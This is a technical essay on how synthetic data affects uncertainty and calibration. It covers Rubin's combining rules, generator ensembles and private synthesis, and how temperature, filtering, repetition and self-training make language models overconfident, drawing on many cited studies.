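Suppose a clinic has lost half its readings for each sex. The generator is built on the assumption that men and women have the same average, while the analyst wants to estimate the difference. If the averages are the same, this assumption brings the estimate closer to the truth, and the answer is more precise than the analyst's interval implies. If the true difference is 4, the analyst will find a difference of about 2, however many datasets are created, because the imputed half of the data contains no difference.

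Xie and Meng study only cases in which the generator's and the analyst's assumptions are all true but one set is more restrictive. Even then, 95% intervals from Rubin's missing-data rule may cover the true value less than 95% of the time if the generator makes more assumptions than the analyst. Coverage is correct if the generator makes fewer assumptions and the analyst's method uses the data efficiently. The data holder should therefore build the most general generator that is practical, particularly since later users can rarely find out what it assumed.

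Xie and Meng also offer two simple safeguards. The analyst can double the variance from Rubin's rule or, for a single quantity, add the two standard errors $\sqrt U$ and $\sqrt B$ instead of adding the variances. For the clinic with 50 missing readings and many imputations, either raises the standard error from 1.41 to 2. Both safeguards guarantee at least the stated coverage however uncongenial the two models are, provided each model allows for the truth. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the generator that wrongly treats men and women alike.

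Something similar happens in machine learning when developers choose a model by testing it on synthetic data. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) trained seven kinds of predictive model on synthetic prostate cancer records from CTGAN. Logistic regression, the simplest of them, did best on real patients but ranked fourth on held-out records from the same generator. The more complex models had learned the generator's mistakes, which raised their scores on that test. When the researchers tested each model on data from other copies of the generator, all seven ranked in the same order as on real patients.

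### Errors that all the datasets share

The spread between datasets reflects only errors that differ from one dataset to another. Suppose the clinic's machine reads 2 too high. The means of all five synthetic datasets will then be about 2 too high, but $U$ will still be 1, $B$ will be 2 and the standard error will be 1.18. Only about 61% of nominal 95% intervals would contain the true mean, and this could not be detected from the synthetic data.

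Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, work out which errors more datasets can reduce. They consider someone who trains a predictive model on each of $K$ synthetic datasets and averages the predictions. The expected squared error is

$$\frac{V_{\text{records}}+V_{\text{generator}}}{K}+V_{\text{real}}+\text{bias}^2+\text{noise}$$

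The two variances in the fraction come from random variation in which records the generator produced and which parameters it used. $V_{\text{real}}$ comes from random variation in which real people were in the original data. Only the fraction shrinks as $K$ grows. Compared with one dataset, two give half of the possible reduction, ten give 90% and a hundred give 99%.

$V_{\text{real}}$ and the bias both stay the same size. With proper parameter draws, the combining rules can estimate $V_{\text{real}}$, but even then they can't detect the bias.

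In *Inference with Imputed Data*, the economist Charles Manski makes the more general objection that drawing many imputations is just a numerical method for averaging over the imputer's model. More draws bring the result closer to what that model implies, which may be far from the truth. For example, in the 2011 US data on family poverty, 38% of families were missing income information. The Census Bureau's imputations gave a poverty rate of 17.6%, but without assumptions about the missing incomes, the data were compatible with any rate from 13.9% to 33.9%.

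Manski would rather report the whole range, and he extends his criticism to synthetic data made for privacy. The criticism seems weaker there. Nobody knows the incomes of families who refused to give them, but a hospital that publishes synthetic patient records has the real ones and can check whether the generator reproduces a particular result. The analyst can't check this and has to trust that the hospital checked the right things.

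### Ensembles of generators

Calculating a range of plausible parameters is impractical for a large neural network, so machine learning researchers have tried to get the benefits of multiple datasets without doing so. Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar call their version the Deep Generative Ensemble. They trained CTGAN up to 20 times on the same real data, each time from a different random starting point, and generated one dataset from each trained model. They trained a classifier on each dataset and averaged the classifiers' predictions.

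They tested the result on six datasets. Four held real census, prostate cancer, breast cancer and Covid-19 records, and two were simple artificial problems, for which "real" in the table means the original data that CTGAN learned to imitate. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one:

| Training data | Average score on real cases |
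|---|---|
| Real data | 0.927 |
| One synthetic dataset, one classifier | 0.889 |
| One synthetic dataset, ensemble of classifiers | 0.897 |
| 20 synthetic datasets pooled, one classifier | 0.912 |
| 5 synthetic datasets, one classifier each | 0.920 |
| 20 synthetic datasets, one classifier each | 0.929 |

An ensemble of classifiers trained on one dataset gained little, so most of the improvement came from using different generators. Using different generators also gave more realistic estimates of performance. Averaged over five datasets, a classifier's true score was 0.738, but it scored 0.841 on data from its own generator and 0.724 on data from the others.

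These scores measure ranking, and a model can rank cases well while giving each a probability that is too extreme. The evidence on uncertainty is less direct. Classifiers trained on different generators' data disagreed most where real records were sparse, whereas classifiers trained on a single dataset tended to agree there and were too confident. The ensemble was also right more often among predictions above any given confidence, though some of that may reflect its better accuracy.

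The ensemble also doesn't really meet Rubin's condition. Van Breugel and colleagues call their method a crude approximation to drawing parameters from the plausible range. Each of the 20 copies has a different random start, which changes what it learns, but all of them train on data from the same people. For a simple generator such as the clinic's normal distribution, retraining on the same 100 readings would give the same mean every time, and $B$ would be no larger than if the clinic had never retrained it. Resampling the patients before each training run would come closer to meeting the condition.

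### Allowing for privacy noise

The rules have worked as intended with a generator designed for them. In *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Räisä, Kaski and colleagues (2022) consider data holders who add random noise to protect individuals. The researchers' generator uses only noisy counts of how many people have each combination of characteristics. Because they know how much noise was added, they can calculate which parameters are plausible given both the noise and the limited sample, and draw a new set for each synthetic dataset.

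They first tested this on 2,000 artificial records with three yes-or-no variables. They generated 100 synthetic datasets, combined the results with the fully synthetic rule and repeated the process 100 times. Coverage was close to 95%. When they analysed the output of four existing private generators as if it were real data, the intervals were too narrow, even when the privacy noise was negligible. Applying Rubin's rules to that output didn't produce useful results, because the four generators don't draw their parameters in the way the rules require.

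Räisä and colleagues also removed each part of their own method in turn. The method was overconfident without multiple datasets, and also without the allowance for noise, except at weaker privacy settings, where there was little noise.

On 46,043 census records with ten variables, the paper's method was the only one whose intervals consistently contained the real data's regression coefficients about as often as they should. This is the clearest demonstration that synthetic data can yield valid intervals. However, the method's most accurate version took up to ten hours to run, compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary private generator. The method also handles only categorical data, and the data holder must choose counts that capture the relationships analysts will later want to study.

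*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) argues that the combining rules are valid under their stated assumptions but hard to scale to data with many interrelated variables. It also argues that deep generators can represent such data, but that nothing in their design makes the resulting inferences valid, so researchers have to test or correct those inferences.

### The cost for large language models

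A developer following Rubin's procedure with $K=5$ would need five separately trained generators, five synthetic datasets and five final models. At the scale of the Trinity language model, that would mean generating over 40 trillion tokens and training on 85 trillion, in addition to training the generators. Users would have to run all five models for every answer.

Some variants need less computation. By Räisä and Honkela's formula, two versions would give half of the possible reduction in error. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that the copies of a generator could share some of their parameters, though any mistake in the shared part would then appear in all of them. A developer could also use five generators to produce the synthetic text and train one final model on the mixture. In the Deep Generative Ensemble experiments, pooling achieved over half of the improvement in ranking. The mixture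 can also preserve some doubt about individual cases if the generators give conflicting answers, but with only one final model, there would be no spread between models to measure.

Even with five final models, the combining rules would not apply directly. They need an estimate and a naive variance from every dataset, and a language model normally gives an answer or a probability without a standard error. The developer could compare the five answers but would have no $U$ to subtract. And if all five generators had learned from the same web pages, the five models would probably agree on a mistake repeated on thousands of those pages.

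## How generated labels and answers lose their uncertainty

Most developers train on one generator's output, so they can't compute Rubin's error bars. The new model's probabilities can still be as good as the generator's, depending on how the developer samples the answers, which ones they keep and how often the model trains on them.

### Faithful sampling

Suppose that 80% of patients with certain symptoms have infection A and 20% have infection B, and nothing else about them helps to tell the two apart. A generator gives exactly these probabilities. A developer uses it to diagnose many such patients, drawing A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and then trains a new model, the student, on the results with log loss. If the generator gives answer $y$ the probability $q(y)$ and the student gives it $p(y)$, the student's average loss is

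$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the student. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the generator's and is zero only if they are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the student copies the generator's probabilities. In the example, the student's average loss is 0.50 if it gives A a probability of 0.8, and 0.61 if it gives A a probability of 0.94.

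With enough examples and a flexible enough student, then, the student is as well calibrated on real patients as the generator, provided the training questions resemble the real ones. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) tested something very close to this by training language models with 300 million parameters to imitate one with 3 billion. At each position in a web text, they sampled next tokens from the larger model's probabilities and used the frequencies as the training target. With about 12 different tokens per position, the student's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.8%, against 0.7% for a student trained on the full probabilities. Even with an average of 2.4 tokens, it was only 1.0%.

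The larger model in that experiment was almost perfectly calibrated, but many generators aren't. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the calibration of six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after instruction tuning. The average ECE was about 0.06 before tuning and 0.22 after, when the models were used in the usual chat format. Even faithful sampling from a tuned model passes that error into the synthetic data.

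### Sampling temperature

Developers often sample at a low temperature because the answers are more reliable. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two possible answers, this raises the odds to the power $1/T$.

At $T=1$, the odds of infection A stay at 4 to 1. At $T=0.5$, they become 16 to 1, so 94% of the labels are A and 6% are B. If a student learns these frequencies and then generates labels for another student, labeling at $T=0.5$ squares the odds again to 256 to 1, and 99.6% of the labels are A. A temperature of zero means always choosing the most likely answer, so every label is A after a single round.

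The student's accuracy stays at 80%, because its top diagnosis is always A and A is right for 80% of patients. But its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.14 after one round and by almost 0.20 after two. A test that only counted correct diagnoses would not detect this overconfidence.

A temperature of 1 isn't always best. If the generator were overconfident and gave A a probability of 0.94, sampling at $T=2$ would bring the labels back to 80% and 20%. To choose that temperature, the developer would need to compare the generator's probabilities with real outcomes.

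Other common settings also sharpen the labels. Top-p sampling with $p=0.95$ keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. It leaves an 80/20 choice unchanged but turns a 96/4 choice into 100/0, which is one way rare cases disappear. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that even a perfect model's output would contain too many likely sequences, because common ways of generating text favour them.

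Anshumann and colleagues tested how a student model's calibration changes when it learns from only the larger model's most likely tokens instead of randomly drawn ones. With the top 3 tokens, the student's expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 10.6%. With the top 12, it was 4.7%, about six times as high as with a similar number of random tokens. Dropping the unlikely tokens shifts their probability to the likely ones, and the student learns the inflated values.

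### Keeping only correct answers

Developers rarely train on everything a generator produces. Where they can, they check its output against something outside the model, such as a proof checker for mathematics, a unit test for code (a short program that runs the code and checks that the result is right) or a laboratory test for medicine. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such checks stay reliable as models improve, because they don't depend on what the model already knows.

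Training only on labels that pass a perfect check can still make a student overconfident. Among 100 of the patients above, 80 have infection A and 20 have B. The generator makes one random guess for each patient, and the laboratory confirms or rejects it. On average, the generator is right for 64 of the patients with A and 4 of those with B. The developer keeps these 68 correct labels, and 94% of them are A, the same share that sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would give.

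| Answers the developer keeps | Labels that are correct | Student's probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| All, one guess per patient | 68% | 0.80 |
| Correct ones, one guess per patient | 100% | 0.94 |
| Correct ones, up to ten guesses per patient | 100% | 0.82 |
| The majority answer for each patient | 80% | 1.00 |

The right probability is 0.80 in every row, so the least accurate labels give the best-calibrated student. Filtering goes wrong because it discards patients unevenly. Patients with infection B are a fifth of the total but account for half of the 32 rejected guesses. Allowing more guesses fixes most of this, since nearly every patient ends up with a correct label. The developer could also use the laboratory result as the label, but that isn't enough when the student needs to learn a proof or a program and not just a final answer.

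Filtering out wrong answers also changes the mix of easy and hard questions. If a generator answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 30% of hard ones, and it answers 1,000 of each, the filter keeps 900 easy questions and 300 hard ones. Hard questions fall from half of the training data to a quarter. A student model that can't recognise a hard question from its wording will then assign too high a probability to the obvious answer.

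Training on checked answers can still improve calibration. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on seven tasks. For arithmetic and trivia questions, they used the model's own answers and kept only the correct ones. Average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 82.0%, and the ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. These gains can't all be attributed to the filtering, because the training data also included examples of judging whether an answer was correct, and the researchers used such judgements to measure confidence on the arithmetic and trivia questions.

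They also trained the same model on the same data with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers instead of training the model to match their frequencies. This reduced the ECE only to 0.135, with an accuracy of 80.6%. The clinic example shows why rewards sharpen probabilities even when the reward is always right. If a model gets one point for each correct diagnosis and diagnoses A with probability $p$, its average reward is $0.8p+0.2(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=1$, whereas log loss on the same patients is smallest at $p=0.8$.

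### Keeping confident answers

Without an outside check, developers often filter generated data by the model's confidence or by a majority vote among its answers. The effect on the labels depends on whether they discard questions or answers. If they drop every question on which the generator is unsure but keep all its sampled answers to the others, the remaining labels still have the right frequencies, but the student gets no training on hard questions. If they drop the less likely answers, the 80/20 question becomes a 100/0 question, as in the last row of the table.

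Taking more votes makes the majority answer more stable but doesn't correct it if it is wrong, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves. For example, an answer that a model gives with probability 0.6 wins a vote of 101 samples about 98% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

Filtering labels by confidence can also distort analyses that use them. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) used GPT-5-nano to label about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee by whether they favoured tighter or looser policy. They then estimated how the committee's stance varied with inflation. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with the model's labels. Keeping only labels with a stated confidence above 90, a filter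 meant to improve the data, reduced the slope further to 0.0261. This is a single case based on 37 documents.

Models also overrate their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and an answer, and measured the probability it gave to the answer being correct. This probability averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. Developers who use a generator to check its own output could reduce this bias by presenting the answers as someone else's.

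### Repeated examples

Repeating every record equally often shouldn't affect a simple model, because the same probabilities still give the lowest average loss, but it does affect a neural network that can memorise individual examples. Across many patients, faithful labels are 80% A and 20% B, but each patient has only one label. A network that trains repeatedly on the same patients can get a lower loss by learning each patient's label with near certainty than by predicting an 80% chance of A. Ten rewrites of one generated case note have much the same effect, and they are harder to spot than exact copies because the wording differs.

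Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, separated the effect of repetition from that of sampling. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its answers and repeated the process for five rounds. In theory, a model that trains on faithful samples of its own output shouldn't change on average. At the current parameters $\theta$, the expected update is proportional to

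$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Any steady increase in confidence must therefore come from some other feature of the training. The usual set-up has two candidates, top-p sampling and two passes over each answer. The researchers removed each in turn and measured how much of the entropy in the model's answers survived a round:

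| Training | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, faithful sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, faithful sampling | 100.3% |

The model lost about twice as much entropy from two passes over half the answers as from one pass over all of them, though both involve the same number of training steps. So repetition itself reduces entropy, beyond the effect of extra training. The last row comes from a single run, but it matches the theory's prediction.

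The researchers also tested confidence on 600 unrelated multiple-choice questions, after rescaling the original model's confidence to match its accuracy. After five rounds of the usual training, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, though accuracy had barely changed. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. With one pass, confidence was 1.7 points below accuracy. With one pass and faithful sampling, it was 7.3 points below, so keeping the entropy of generated answers constant doesn't guarantee good calibration on other tasks.

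As expected, the model ended up overconfident, by 4.6 points in a single run, when it trained on the half of the answers it was more confident in. Training on a random half left it almost exactly calibrated. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues designed a loss function that works in the opposite direction, by ignoring tokens to which the model already gives a high probability. In experiments by Sumit and colleagues, this loss function left the model 1.9 points underconfident with a probability threshold of 0.9.

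### A model's own labels as evidence

In self-training, a model labels new examples and then learns from those labels. In the earlier example, three patients shared an unusual combination of symptoms and all had an infection, so Laplace's rule gave the next such patient a 0.8 chance of infection. Suppose the model now labels 100 new, untested patients with the same symptoms. If it gives them all its top answer, infected, and counts these labels as data, its estimate rises to $(103+1)/(103+2)=0.99$.

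The model also becomes much harder to correct if the first three infections were a coincidence. Three uninfected patients would have brought the original estimate down to 0.5, but now it would take 103. Faithful sampling doesn't raise the estimate, since 80 infected labels out of 100 give $(83+1)/(103+2) = 0.8$. But it would still take 63 uninfected patients to bring the estimate down to 0.5, because the model counts the generated labels as real patients.

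He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small language model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confident answers. For 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. They also prove that majority-vote rewards drive the probability of the initial majority answer towards 1, if the majority stays the same and each update makes that answer more likely.

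On a larger set of problems, majority-vote training at first worked as well as training on the true answers. Later, the model's answers to each problem became more alike while its accuracy fell. The best settings tested delayed this to about 1,000 training steps but didn't prevent it. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), repeated self-training on consensus answers lowered the accuracy of a small model that reads images and text, with no early gain. The study suggests that the model's answers were too alike and reinforced early mistakes, though it did not test this explanation.

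Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a good explanation for the early success. Wrong labels don't always strengthen themselves, because a language model learns from many problems at once. Wilson and colleagues found that a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. They calculated that, in one batch, the combined update still made correct answers more likely for 82% of the problems whose majority answer was wrong. The updates from wrong labels pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out, while those from correct labels reinforced one another.

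Errors cancel out only if they are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 30% of the correctness labels at random, the average direction of learning didn't change. When they reversed about the same share based on answer length, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. A misconception that appears on thousands of web pages is more like the second case, because a generator would repeat it across many questions.

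Training on majority-vote labels, which treat a model's most common answer to each problem as correct, made the model more accurate but also more overconfident. At the start of training, the share of answers that matched the majority answer was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. After 20 steps, this gap grew to 15 points with majority-vote labels but stayed at 9 to 10 with true answers. On 500 test problems, majority-vote labels raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true answers raised it to 84.5%.

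### Soft labels

The direct remedy is to train the student on the generator's whole probability distribution, called a soft label, instead of a single answer. Training a student on another model's outputs is called distillation. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the example of a four-option question with the target probabilities 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.00. The student would learn only that the first option is right from a single label, but with the soft label it also learns that the third is plausible and the fourth is not.

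For the patients with an 80/20 diagnosis, every soft label is 0.8 and 0.2. This has the same effect as an unlimited number of faithful samples. Soft labels also make repeating examples much less risky, because a student model that memorises a patient's target memorises 0.8 rather than 1.

The student still inherits the generator's mistakes. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, distilled a language model into a much smaller one on algebra problems. The generator's average confidence was 74.5% and its accuracy was 44.7%. The student's confidence was 48% and its accuracy was 26.6%, so most of the gap remained. They then trained a small classifier on the generator's internal activations and the true answers. The classifier's confidence of 52% was close to its accuracy of 50.3%, and a student trained on its soft labels had a confidence of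 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%.

Training a model to state a good measure of confidence can also fail if that measure isn't the chance of being correct. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) trained a model to state how often it gave the same answer when sampled repeatedly. That frequency had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, but the trained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.432.

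Even a correct soft label leaves out how much evidence supports it, so soft labels can keep probabilities from becoming too extreme without making error bars more accurate.

The practical obstacles are storage and access. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that storing a probability for every possible token at each position in a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes, so they store a random sample. Lack of access is harder to work around. Brown and Russell's method requires the generator's internal activations, which companies don't release for closed models such as GPT-5.2, and Xie and colleagues note that some services don't provide output probabilities either. When those probabilities are unavailable, a developer can ask the same question many times and use the frequencies of the answers, provided the service samples according to the model's actual probabilities.

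Another option is to prompt the generator for its confidence. Wang and colleagues turned each score and stated confidence into a soft label and trained a small classifier on the results. This reduced the ECE by 43.2% on average across their datasets. There was a lot of room for improvement, since the stated confidence of the eight language models they tested had an average ECE between 0.34 and 0.54.

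## What experiments show about calibration

Most experiments compare a model trained on synthetic data with one trained on real data, measuring how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy on real questions. Some find that the model trained on synthetic data is better calibrated, and others find that it is worse. The two datasets nearly always differ in more than their origin, and few experiments control for how developers sample, filter and repeat generated answers.

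### Alpaca and OpenAssistant

In an early comparison of this kind, Zhu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on two collections of requests and responses. An OpenAI model wrote the first, Alpaca, by expanding 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 examples. Volunteers wrote the second, OpenAssistant, which supplied about 11,000 English examples. The researchers cut both collections to the same size and trained on each for three passes. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) on three tests: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.

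Training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. On MMLU, one pass over OpenAssistant left the model better calibrated than the original LLaMA, but calibration quickly got worse with further passes. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so the growing calibration error came mostly from changes in confidence. The paper shows expected calibration error only in a bar chart, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

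Zhu and colleagues blame a lack of variety in Alpaca's responses. In a plot of numerical summaries of the responses' meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's spread out more evenly. They admit that the link to calibration is mostly intuition. The collections also differ in topic and tone, and the volunteers' answers in OpenAssistant are often personal or emotional in a way that Alpaca's are not. Testing the explanation properly would require a machine-written collection as varied as OpenAssistant, or a human-written one as repetitive as Alpaca.

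The training method also mattered. When the researchers repeated the experiment with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra parameters, additional passes changed ECE by only about 0.001 in many cases. On MMLU, the model trained on Alpaca behaved much like the one trained on OpenAssistant. This suggests that much of the harm came from fitting a small dataset too closely, which can happen with human-written data too.

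### Overconfidence from post-training in general

A chat model can become overconfident even without synthetic data. After pretraining a model on a large body of text, developers post-train it, usually with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that average ECE in six open models rose from about 0.06 to 0.22. That rise reflects the combined effect of all of post-training and the chat template, the formatting that marks which words belong to the user and which to the model. They also measured the two effects separately.

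Post-training added 13.1 percentage points to expected calibration error (ECE) on average, and the chat template added another 2.7. The increase varied widely between models. Without the template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 for the largest Llama model but from 0.062 to 0.384 for the smallest Gemma. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage didn't solve the problem. The larger Qwen model's ECE on these stated percentages was 0.40 before post-training and 0.68 afterwards in the chat format.

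We can't tell from these figures how much of the harm came from synthetic examples, because the experiment treats post-training as a single step. It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributes. Zhu and colleagues found that it did no further damage to a model already tuned on Alpaca, but they used LoRA for that stage, which may have limited the damage.

Even ordinary fine-tuning has unpredictable effects on confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined six models on translation, question answering and mathematics, using established datasets and twelve ways of scoring confidence. Fine-tuning made the score less useful in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and more useful in 104 (47 of them significant).

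"Useful" here means that the score ranks better outputs above worse ones, so these counts don't measure calibration. But the study found that scores based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident after fine-tuning, while scores based on agreement between repeated answers tended to become underconfident. A model that grows more confident after training on synthetic data might have done the same after training on real data, so a before-and-after comparison needs a matching run on real data.

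### Raising the share of synthetic data

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, varied the share of synthetic data. They used models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They first fine-tuned each model on real examples of a task and had it generate new examples, which they did not filter. They then fine-tuned the model again on training sets with 0% to 50% synthetic data.

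In one test, the researchers repeated the process three times with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, school mathematics problems and 30% synthetic data. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.08 to 0.14 in the first round, then to 0.21 and 0.28. Accuracy fell from 24.1% to 23.8%, then to 21.3% and 18.9%. They conclude that worsening calibration is an early warning of a fall in accuracy.

The paper gives the first-round accuracy as 23.8% in the table of repeated rounds and the accompanying text, but as 19.3% in three other tables for the same model, problems and share of synthetic data. If 19.3% is right, accuracy had already fallen by a fifth when ECE first rose, so the rise gave no early warning.

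The discrepancy also changes what happened to the model's confidence. According to the paper, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 5 points at the start and by 11 after the first round. Adding this gap to the accuracy gives the average confidence:

| Version | Accuracy | Gap | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before synthetic data | 24.1% | 5 points | 29.1% |
| After one round, first figure | 23.8% | 11 points | 34.8% |
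| After one round, second figure | 19.3% | 11 points | 30.3% |

With the first figure, the model became more confident while its accuracy hardly changed. With the second, its confidence hardly changed but it became worse at mathematics. Both would count as overconfidence, but synthetic data would have raised the model's confidence only in the first case.

Du and colleagues also report that a rise in ECE of at least 50% predicted a significant loss of accuracy in the next round, with 91% precision and 87% recall. That claim depends on accuracies like the disputed one, so developers shouldn't rely on it. They also say that performance stays within 3% of the baseline below a "safe" limit of 20% synthetic data. Developers shouldn't put much weight on that limit either, because in the paper's own results, accuracy on mathematics fell from 24.1% to 22.8% at that share, a relative loss of about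 5%.

Even if the numbers were consistent, the experiment would not isolate the effect of the data's origin. Synthetic examples replaced real ones, so models trained on more synthetic data also saw fewer real examples. The model that generated the data solves only 24% of test problems, so it probably wrote many wrong solutions to its own problems. The results therefore apply to unfiltered, low-quality data from a weak model, and much less to the checked answers that many developers use.

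### Models trained on their own answers

Xie and colleagues reduced ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, but most of the data that taught the model how confident to be was real, so the result is weaker evidence for self-generated data than it seems. Four of the seven tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, and for these the researchers used the original labels rather than self-generated answers. Average ECE on those four tasks fell from 0.165 to 0.022.

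On the other three tasks, arithmetic and a trivia test with and without supporting documents, the model did train on its own answers. But its confidence came from judging whether those answers were correct, and it learned to do this from examples that the researchers had checked against reference answers. Average ECE on these tasks fell from 0.161 to 0.049.

The improvement was largest where the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy had been widest. The researchers sorted the trivia answers by confidence into ten equal groups. Without documents, the original model had an average confidence of 1.00 in the fifth group and an accuracy of 45%. After fine-tuning, the fifth group had an average confidence of 0.46 and an accuracy of 44%.

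The study includes one comparison of human-written and self-generated solutions, but only for accuracy. Fine-tuning on the human-written arithmetic solutions reduced the model's accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on its own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. Xie and colleagues think the human-written solutions disrupted the model's usual way of reasoning. Synthetic data can evidently suit a model better than real data, and it would be useful to know whether this also holds for calibration.

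*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) also used models' own track records. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before they were trained to predict that accuracy and 0.73 afterwards. Some of this difference may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the untrained models stated their confidence in words, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from their internal activations. Correlation, like ranking, doesn't measure whether confidence is too high overall.

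Training can even make a model more confident and less overconfident at once. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a type of self-distillation in which the same model acts as student and teacher. The student answers a question and states its confidence. The teacher gets the same question plus extra help, such as a correct solution, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, including those for the tokens that state confidence. A teacher that has seen the solution can reasonably be almost certain, but the student learns to express that certainty without having seen the solution.

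On science questions, one self-distillation method raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence from 90% to 97%. Its accuracy rose much more, from 31% to 49%, so its overconfidence fell from 59 points to 48. Confidence also rose and overconfidence fell in all eight combinations of two models, two tasks and two training methods. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the severe overconfidence that remained, which was over 30 points in seven of the eight cases.

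The loss function can make this kind of teacher more harmful. Take the patients of whom 80% have infection A and 20% have infection B, and suppose the teacher sees the laboratory result and gives the confirmed infection a probability of 0.99. A student that learned from the teacher's sampled diagnoses with log loss would give A a probability of $0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.01=0.79$, which is about right. But the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction, from student to teacher. The best the student can do is then to average the teacher's log odds:

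$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}=0.8\log 99-0.2\log 99\approx 2.76$$

This gives A a probability of 0.94. The teacher is right about every patient, and the student still ends up overconfident.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the confidence in the training text with the student's own success rate, which they measure by sampling several answers without the extra help and checking them. This reduced the size of the gap in all eight combinations, but Qwen3-8B became underconfident on science questions, by 12 points with one training method and 3 with the other. In these tests, as in the work by Xie and colleagues, the information that improved calibration came from outside the model.

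### Generated photographs

Image classifiers allow comparisons at a much larger scale. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, tested versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Some had trained on real photographs, some on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, and some on a random mixture. The researchers measured ECE on real photographs from the ImageNet benchmark:

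| Training images | ECE, 64 million images | ECE, 371 million images | Accuracy, 371 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.22 | 0.14 | 66% |
| Synthetic | 0.25 | 0.16 | 55% |
| Mixture | 0.16 | 0.11 | 66% |

Synthetic images alone gave slightly worse calibration than real ones, and the mixture gave the best, even though it contained fewer real photographs than the all-real set of the same size. Adding more synthetic images also improved calibration, whereas the coverage of a naive confidence interval gets worse as the synthetic dataset grows. One reason may be that Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge number of web images, so the extra images could add information missing from the smaller set.

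The prompt mattered more than whether the images were real or synthetic. Singh and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on 16 million generated images with fixed labels. ECE was 0.28 when the prompt contained only the object's name. Adding a descriptive caption reduced it to 0.16 and raised accuracy from 51% to 60%. Singh and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied images, which fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation for Alpaca.

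ECE doesn't show whether these models were overconfident or underconfident. Their good calibration on ordinary photographs also did not extend to ImageNet-A, a collection of unusual real photographs that are especially hard for classifiers. All the models were poorly calibrated on it, though those trained on real images generally did better.

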